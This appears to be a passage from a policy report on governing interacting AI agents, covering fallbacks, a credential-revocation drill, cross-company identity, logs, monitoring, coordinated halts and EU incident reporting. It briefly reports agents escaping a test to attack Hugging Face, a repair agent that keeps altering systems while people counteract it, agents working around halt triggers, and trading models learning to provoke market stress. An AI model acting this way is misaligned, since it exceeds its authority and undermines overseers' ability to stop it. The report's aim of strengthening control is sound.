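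A backup may depend on the thing that failed. If the retailer's pricing agent stops because its hosted model is down, a repair agent on the same model stops too. During the AWS outage, engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue the recovery. Some customers elsewhere in the world could not run Redshift queries because a login check relied on AWS's Virginia region. Tracing the arrows backwards from each backup and repair tool on a dependency map would reveal many of these links.

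Backups also tend to be designed for parts that stop responding when they fail. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. In the outage, the system returned wrong answers instead, so the site accepted them and locked out legitimate users. A faulty language model is also likely to keep answering, so a fallback triggered only by an error message would never start.

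### Should AI agents handle incidents?

The software engineer Boris Tane argues that AI agents should be the first to respond to incidents (summarised in Hochstein, 2026, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*). An agent would investigate each alert, fix what it could, and call a person only for new problems, with the evidence already collected. Tane has started a company based on this idea, but there are other reasons to consider it. Some loops run too fast for people to respond, and engineers woken at 3 a.m. make mistakes. Even Hochstein, a reliability specialist, expects agents to fix many incidents.

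Hochstein worries about incidents in which an AI agent tries to fix a problem it cannot fix. Each failed repair would change the system, so the people who eventually join would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had done. They may even have to counteract the agent's changes while it continues to make more. Hochstein is making a prediction and cites no case of an on-call AI agent doing this. But AWS engineers did have to turn off ordinary protective automation before they could restore service.

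Both arguments can be right, because one is mostly about typical incidents and the other about the worst. Suppose a person takes 45 minutes to fix each of 100 incidents, or 75 hours in total. An agent fixes 80 of them in five minutes each, passes 15 to a person after five minutes, and makes five so much worse that each takes six hours. If the person needs the usual 45 minutes for each of the 15, the total falls to about 49 hours. The agent saves time overall as long as the five worst incidents average less than about 11 hours each, but a hospital might reasonably refuse to accept even one six-hour outage to save time on the others.

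A sensible compromise is to let repair agents take steps that are easy to reverse, such as restarting one service, but limit them to two attempts and have them record each change before making it. People also need a control that disables every repair agent at once and doesn't rely on an AI model or on a credential the agents can change.

### A drill for the retailer

The retailer from the earlier examples can practise revoking the credential that its pricing and purchasing agents share, part 10 in the inventory. In the drill, 400 prices have doubled overnight, and the shop's records don't show which agent changed them because both use the same credential. The IT team revokes it at 8 a.m. on a quiet Tuesday.

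| Part | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pricing agent | Stops, and every price stays as it is, including the wrong ones |
| Purchasing agent | Stops, so about 30 orders a day go unplaced |
| Shop and warehouse scanners | Keep working |
| Orders already with suppliers | Continue to arrive for about five days |
| Sales dataset | Tonight's copy will include sales at the wrong prices |

Staff then restart the system in this order:

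1. Turn off both agents' schedules so that they do not keep retrying, and watch the shop's log until requests with the old credential stop succeeding.
2. Restore the last correct prices from a saved copy, and call suppliers about any suspicious orders.
3. Exclude the affected sales from the dataset, run the forecast, and compare it with the previous day's.
4. Give each agent its own credential with only the permissions it needs. The purchasing agent's should include stock counts, which it cannot read at present.
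5. Restart the purchasing agent, with a person approving each order. It should work from current stock and not simply send the orders it missed.
6. Restart the pricing agent on a small share of products, with a maximum price and a limit on daily changes.
7. Extend it to all products after a few days without trouble, and keep approving orders until the stock loop has gone round at least once, which takes about six days.

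The restart order follows the arrows on the map, so that neither agent starts with a bad forecast. Purchasing restarts before pricing because each day without orders can leave gaps on the shelves about five days later, and those gaps feed the loop that shrinks future orders. Leaving prices unchanged in the meantime does less harm.

The drill will probably expose a disagreement about authority. The pricing manager wants to revoke the credential immediately, the purchasing manager wants orders to continue, and the credential has no owner to decide between them. The retailer could let the operations manager on duty revoke it without asking anyone, and require both agents' managers to approve the restart. The retailer should also time each step, because faster software will not help much if people take 40 minutes to decide and one minute to revoke the credential.

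Once each agent has its own credentials, the retailer should repeat the drill, revoking only the pricing agent's credentials. Orders should continue as normal. If orders stop, the two agents still share something that is missing from the map.

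## Acting across organisations

The retailer could stop both of its agents because it controlled the credential they shared. It cannot switch off a rival's pricing program, read a supplier's logs or find out how many customers are using agents to shop. Firms that trade on a common platform can solve much of this problem by letting the platform's operator monitor and stop their agents. On the open internet nobody has that power, and most of the mechanisms for sharing it exist only as technical standards or proposals.

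### Three tiers of control

Reid and colleagues classify interactions between agents by the minimum governance that any two of them share. One organisation may govern every agent, or several organisations may deploy agents under rules they have agreed or a platform has set. In "open environments", agents interact without common rules or a central authority.

| Tier | Who can map the links | Who can monitor them | Who can halt the agents |
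|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
| Several under agreed rules | Each maps its own part, and the platform operator or the participants can combine the parts | The operator or a joint body, if the rules make participants share data | Each organisation stops its own agents, and the operator can suspend anyone's |
| Open environments | Each organisation, as far as its direct contacts | Nobody for the whole population, though volunteers can pool what they see | Each organisation, for its own agents only |

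Agreed rules can work well even when no one is in overall charge. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow the same international framework.

The tiers apply better to links than to firms, because one firm can have links in all three. The retailer governs its own two agents, could add rules for agents to its contracts with suppliers, and has no agreement with its rivals. A customer who connects an agent without telling the firm effectively chooses the tier for it, although Reid and colleagues treat that choice as the firm's own.

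Shared rules are more reliable than firms' good intentions. A firm that limits its agents' use of a common resource loses out to firms that don't, and sellers whose agents keep prices high have little reason to report it. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, firms spend too little on prevention when failures can spread between them, and the shortfall grows with how far the failures spread. Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $100,000 a year and prevents $60,000 of its own expected losses and $200,000 of other firms'. The firm would lose $40,000 by paying for it, even though the firms as a group would gain $160,000.

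### Identities and logs that work between companies

When an agent causes harm, the people affected need to know who is responsible. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack by AI agents described earlier. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own on 21 July. A system of agent identities might have shortened this five-day delay, but only if the agents still carried their identities after escaping from a test. Services would therefore also have to refuse or restrict agents without identities.

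*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying agents' actions to a legally responsible person or company. Chan and colleagues expect such tools to become as necessary for agents as HTTPS, the standard for secure connections, is for websites. Some closed networks already have a version of this. In Mastercard's system for agents, the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can recognise that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made the purchase.

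For the open internet, the technical standards are mature. A *decentralised identifier* is a name that no single company controls, and a *verifiable credential* is a signed statement about its holder that others can check. Reid and colleagues say the missing piece is an issuer that everyone trusts. They compare it to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that made HTTPS nearly universal by automatically giving websites free certificates. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a Let's Encrypt certificate proves only that somebody controls a web address. Checking that a real company will take responsibility for an agent takes more work and is harder to automate.

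Cancelling an identity is also difficult when no central service stays in contact with everyone who might check it. Current systems rely on credentials that expire quickly. If a credential lasts 24 hours, a faulty agent keeps it for an average of 12 hours after its owner decides to stop it. Shortening the credential's lifetime to ten minutes reduces the average to five minutes, but a million agents would then need about 1,700 renewals a second.

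Verifying an agent's identity also doesn't establish what the agent is currently allowed to do. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller could end up in a dispute even after verifying the buyer's identity. Both sides need to confirm the agent's authority just before they commit.

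To reconstruct a failure, investigators also have to link the logs of different companies. Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign the records of its own agents' actions and that the shared log reveal any later tampering. A signature doesn't prove that a record is true, but it stops the company from quietly changing its account. The US Consolidated Audit Trail shows that a central body can link records even if each firm uses its own numbering, but all brokers can be compelled to take part in that system. If a random 80% of companies joined a voluntary scheme, investigators could follow a five-company chain from end to end only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

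### Monitoring a whole population

Correlated decisions can be almost invisible to each firm and are easiest to see in total activity. Suppose 200 firms each run five shopping agents, and the average correlation between any two agents' decisions to switch supplier is 0.1. Compared with independent decisions, this raises the standard deviation of the number switching in one firm's records by about 18%, which is easy to mistake for chance. Across all 1,000 agents, it rises tenfold.

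A marketplace can calculate such totals for its own site. Germany does something similar for all petrol stations, which since 2013 have had to report price changes within minutes to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office. Assad, Clark and colleagues used these records to find the rise in margins after stations adopted pricing software. A single station could not have found the pattern in its own sales. But the study appeared in a journal seven years after the software became widely available, so it is better evidence for keeping good records than for relying on them for early warning.

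Other proposals involve monitoring what agents can do together. Reid and colleagues describe one by Tomašev and colleagues, who worry that a group of specialised agents could acquire a dangerous ability that none of them has alone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest mapping which agents influence which and looking for places where capability is concentrated. A platform operator could build this map from its own traffic, but no single operator handles all the traffic between agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues say that methods for working from partial data are at an early stage. Tomašev and colleagues have suggested decentralised institutions that might run these methods, but nobody has deployed such institutions at scale.

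Population-level monitoring also depends on knowing who owns each account, because one person may own many of them, as on Moltbook. Adding monitors helps less if they share blind spots. Nagaraj and Lee show that shared blind spots can leave a minimum level of undetected risk, however many monitors there are.

### Halting and undoing actions across operators

No single operator can halt agents across the internet the way a stock exchange can halt trading. A malicious update to a popular tool could be in several registries and running on several cloud services at once. Each operator can block it on its own system, and Reid and colleagues consider the individual techniques well understood. But no standards body has brought the operators together to agree on a joint procedure, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt interrupted other people's business.

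Five operators could agree that any three of them can order a halt. If each has a 90% chance of recognising a real emergency in time, at least three will do so 99% of the time. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly calling for a halt in a given week, at least three will make that mistake in the same week about once every 100,000 weeks. Both figures assume that the operators judge independently. They would be much worse if all five bought their alerts from the same company.

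Reid and colleagues want the triggers for limits on shared resources to be secret so that agents cannot work around them, whereas stock exchanges publish theirs. Secrecy might reduce the rush to act before a limit is reached, but it also makes it harder for firms to prepare for a halt or challenge an unfair one. Operators could publish the procedure, the appeal process and the maximum length of a halt while keeping the exact threshold secret.

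Chan and colleagues also propose tools for undoing agents' actions. A rollback cannot recall goods that another company has shipped, so it is easier to hold transactions for a while before they become final, as Reid and colleagues suggest. A platform that holds each order for an hour, for example, can cancel any order placed in the last hour.

| What shared action needs | Running today | Standards or proposals | What nobody runs |
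|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identifiers that companies give their own agents, and agent payments on card networks | Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials | A widely trusted issuer for all agents |
| Joined logs | Each company's own logs | Signed records and common trace fields | A common audit log for open environments |
| Population-level monitoring | Monitoring of single markets and trades | Maps of influence and pooled statistics | Monitoring across open environments |
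| Halt and rollback | Halts on one exchange, and removal of bad versions from one registry | Joint procedures and tools for undoing actions | Coordinated halts and rollbacks across platforms |

Reid and colleagues argue that these gaps are easier to close now than they will be once large numbers of agents depend on whatever has developed in the meantime. That seems right for identity, since every service that deals with agents would later have to change how it checks them. The argument is less clearly right for monitoring, because nobody yet knows which measurements will be useful.

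### Who reports a failure with several contributors?

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The general limit for reporting is 15 days after the supplier learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure (European Commission, *Article 73*, official online copy).

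*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the Commission's draft guidance on this duty assumes one system, one event and one culprit, and gives outsiders no organised way to report. The paper calls for the guidance to cover harm that builds up over many events or arises from interactions between systems. Two of its authors work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact.

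A hypothetical example shows how far the criticism holds. A fire brigade uses one company's system to rank emergency calls and another's to decide where to send the engines. Both uses are high-risk under the Act. On a busy night, the dispatch system diverts an engine from one caller to a higher-ranked call. The first caller phones again. The ranking system moves repeat callers up the list, so the dispatch system diverts another engine, and another caller has to phone back. The loop continues until somebody dies in a fire that no engine reached in time.

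Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the brigade would have 24 hours to inform the suppliers and the authorities. A system counts as a cause, even an indirect one, if the harm would probably not have happened without it. Both systems pass this test, so both suppliers would have to report. The draft is therefore somewhat less limited to a single culprit than its critics suggest. But the authority would receive two reports, each about one system, and nobody would have a duty to describe the loop. If a third company's traffic forecasts had made the delays worse, that company might have no duty to report, because ordinary forecasting software is not high-risk.

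Each supplier could also argue that its system worked exactly as designed. In the draft guidance, the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, although its examples include "unexpected system behaviour". Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to state that such behaviour can come from interaction between systems. This small change would remove the suppliers' strongest defence.

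The test of causation works badly when many systems each contribute a little. Suppose an emergency booking service fails at 1,000 requests a minute, and the agents of ten companies send 120 each. If any one company's agents had sent nothing, the total would still have been 1,080, and the service would have failed anyway. Under this test, none of the ten companies caused the failure, even though together they caused it. The guidance could deal with this by asking whether a system was part of a group that caused the harm.

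The closest thing to an official reply is a footnote in the draft itself, which quotes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI incident as covering "one or more AI systems". The Commission says it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible, and it could answer part of the criticism by moving those words into the main text. But guidance can only explain the law, and two of the critics' main examples, German fuel prices and the 2010 flash crash, involved uses that the Act does not class as high-risk, so better guidance would not make anyone report them.

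The law also leaves out many outages, because it covers disruptions of infrastructure only if they are irreversible. The draft's examples include destroyed equipment and records that nobody can restore. The AWS outage of October 2025 would probably not have qualified even if AI agents had caused it, because engineers repaired it within about a day.

For electricity, water and much of finance, the draft limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights, since other EU laws already require firms in these sectors to report outages. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but reports of the cascades that matter most may go to energy, cybersecurity or financial authorities rather than to the office best placed to notice that the same AI model was involved each time.

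Reporting can also hinder recovery. Under Article 73, suppliers must tell the authorities before they investigate in ways that alter a system and could obscure the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and overwritten training data among the alterations to consider. A firm that needs to roll back quickly should first save a copy of the faulty state and the logs. The final guidance would be more useful if it stated clearly that firms can halt a system in an emergency without waiting for the authorities to reply.

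The criticism is strongest on the need for reports from outsiders. A biologist noticed the booksellers' price spiral, and economists found the rise in German petrol margins. In both cases, the companies saw only their own side or had little reason to complain. An authority could take reports from anyone and give each suspected incident a number. The fire brigade would pass that number on to both suppliers, so that their two reports would at least go in the same file.

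Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI informed the office about the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One difficulty is that the Act exempts testing before release. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a test and affects real systems.

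*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. These questions are useful, but they go to one developer at a time. An authority looking for a cascade would also have to ask the companies whose systems the agents reached.

### What finance already does

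Financial regulators have the most experience with failures that no single firm can see. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its technology service contracts, which also lists important subcontractors, and give it to its supervisor. Together, the registers map which firms depend on which suppliers.

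In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed every data-quality check. Half of the others failed fewer than five of the 116 checks, so most of the problems were probably fixable. But even a small mistake in the field that identifies the supplier will prevent two banks' entries for the same company from matching.

In November 2025, European supervisors used the registers to name 19 critical technology suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these companies, make recommendations and fine those that withhold information. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms suspend their use of a supplier. None of the 19 was a specialist developer of language models. A bank that rents a model through a cloud company may list the developer only as a subcontractor, if at all, so a model that hundreds of banks share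 could be missing from the registers.

The registers also record contracts rather than behaviour, so they could show that 40 banks use the same model but not that the banks' agents all sell when prices fall. Regulators use joint stress exercises to learn how firms would behave. In one that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a sudden market shock. It then combined their answers and asked how they would respond to the result. Some funds were counting on borrowing from banks that did not intend to lend to them in those conditions, a mismatch that might not have been visible in any single firm's plan.

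The same method would suit AI agents. The firms could submit their agents to a common simulation, which would be faster than asking managers what the agents would do and wouldn't rely on the managers' guesses. Reid and colleagues recommend such joint testing and say that several groups have started to build places to do it. The main difficulty is getting competitors to submit the agents they really use, with their real instructions.

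Financial authorities already worry about AI systems acting alike, though their warnings describe possible behaviour rather than measured behaviour. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across major economies, warned in November 2024 that common models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more correlated. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also said that models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to bring it about.

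Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before a crisis, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk. DORA requires firms to assess supplier concentration but doesn't set a maximum share. A cap would be hard to justify on present evidence, since Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative and pushing banks towards a worse model has its own risks. Requiring the registers to include model developers' names would be an easier first step, and regulators would need that information to set a cap.

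### Objections to shared monitoring

Companies will not want to reveal how their agents work, and their customers may not want anyone to collect records of what they buy. Sharing less data addresses many of these concerns. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customers' data. Cryptographic methods can also let an agent prove that it has enough money without revealing its balance. But totals can still expose a firm if few others contribute to them. If only two companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's.

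Competition law raises a more awkward problem, because shared information can help sellers keep prices high. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices charged by individual makers of ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that the figures had probably helped the firms coordinate. A monitor of pricing agents could have the same effect if its data reached the sellers. It should therefore send detailed prices only to a regulator and publish averages after a delay. Competing firms that set up a monitor themselves would also need legal advice before exchanging information about future prices.

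A central monitor could become a single point of failure. If every transaction needed its approval, an outage would stop them all, much as Cloudflare's faulty proxy stopped traffic to its customers' websites. If the monitor works from copies of the records instead, trade can continue when it fails, and each firm should keep its own limits as a backup. Requiring several operators to agree on a halt would make it harder for one attacker to trigger a false one. The monitor's data could still be stolen, and a good map of how agents depend on one another would show an attacker where to strike. Deleting old records and storing different parts separately would limit how much a thief could take.

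Taking part would be disproportionately expensive for small firms. If it costs $50,000 a year, that is 5% of revenue for a firm with sales of $1 million, but 0.005% for one with sales of $1 billion. Free automatic tools would help, as they did with website certificates. If lawmakers exempted firms with fewer than ten agents, they would leave out all 200 firms in the earlier example, which together run 1,000 agents whose decisions are correlated. It would be better for the marketplace they all use to report on their behalf, since it already has the records.
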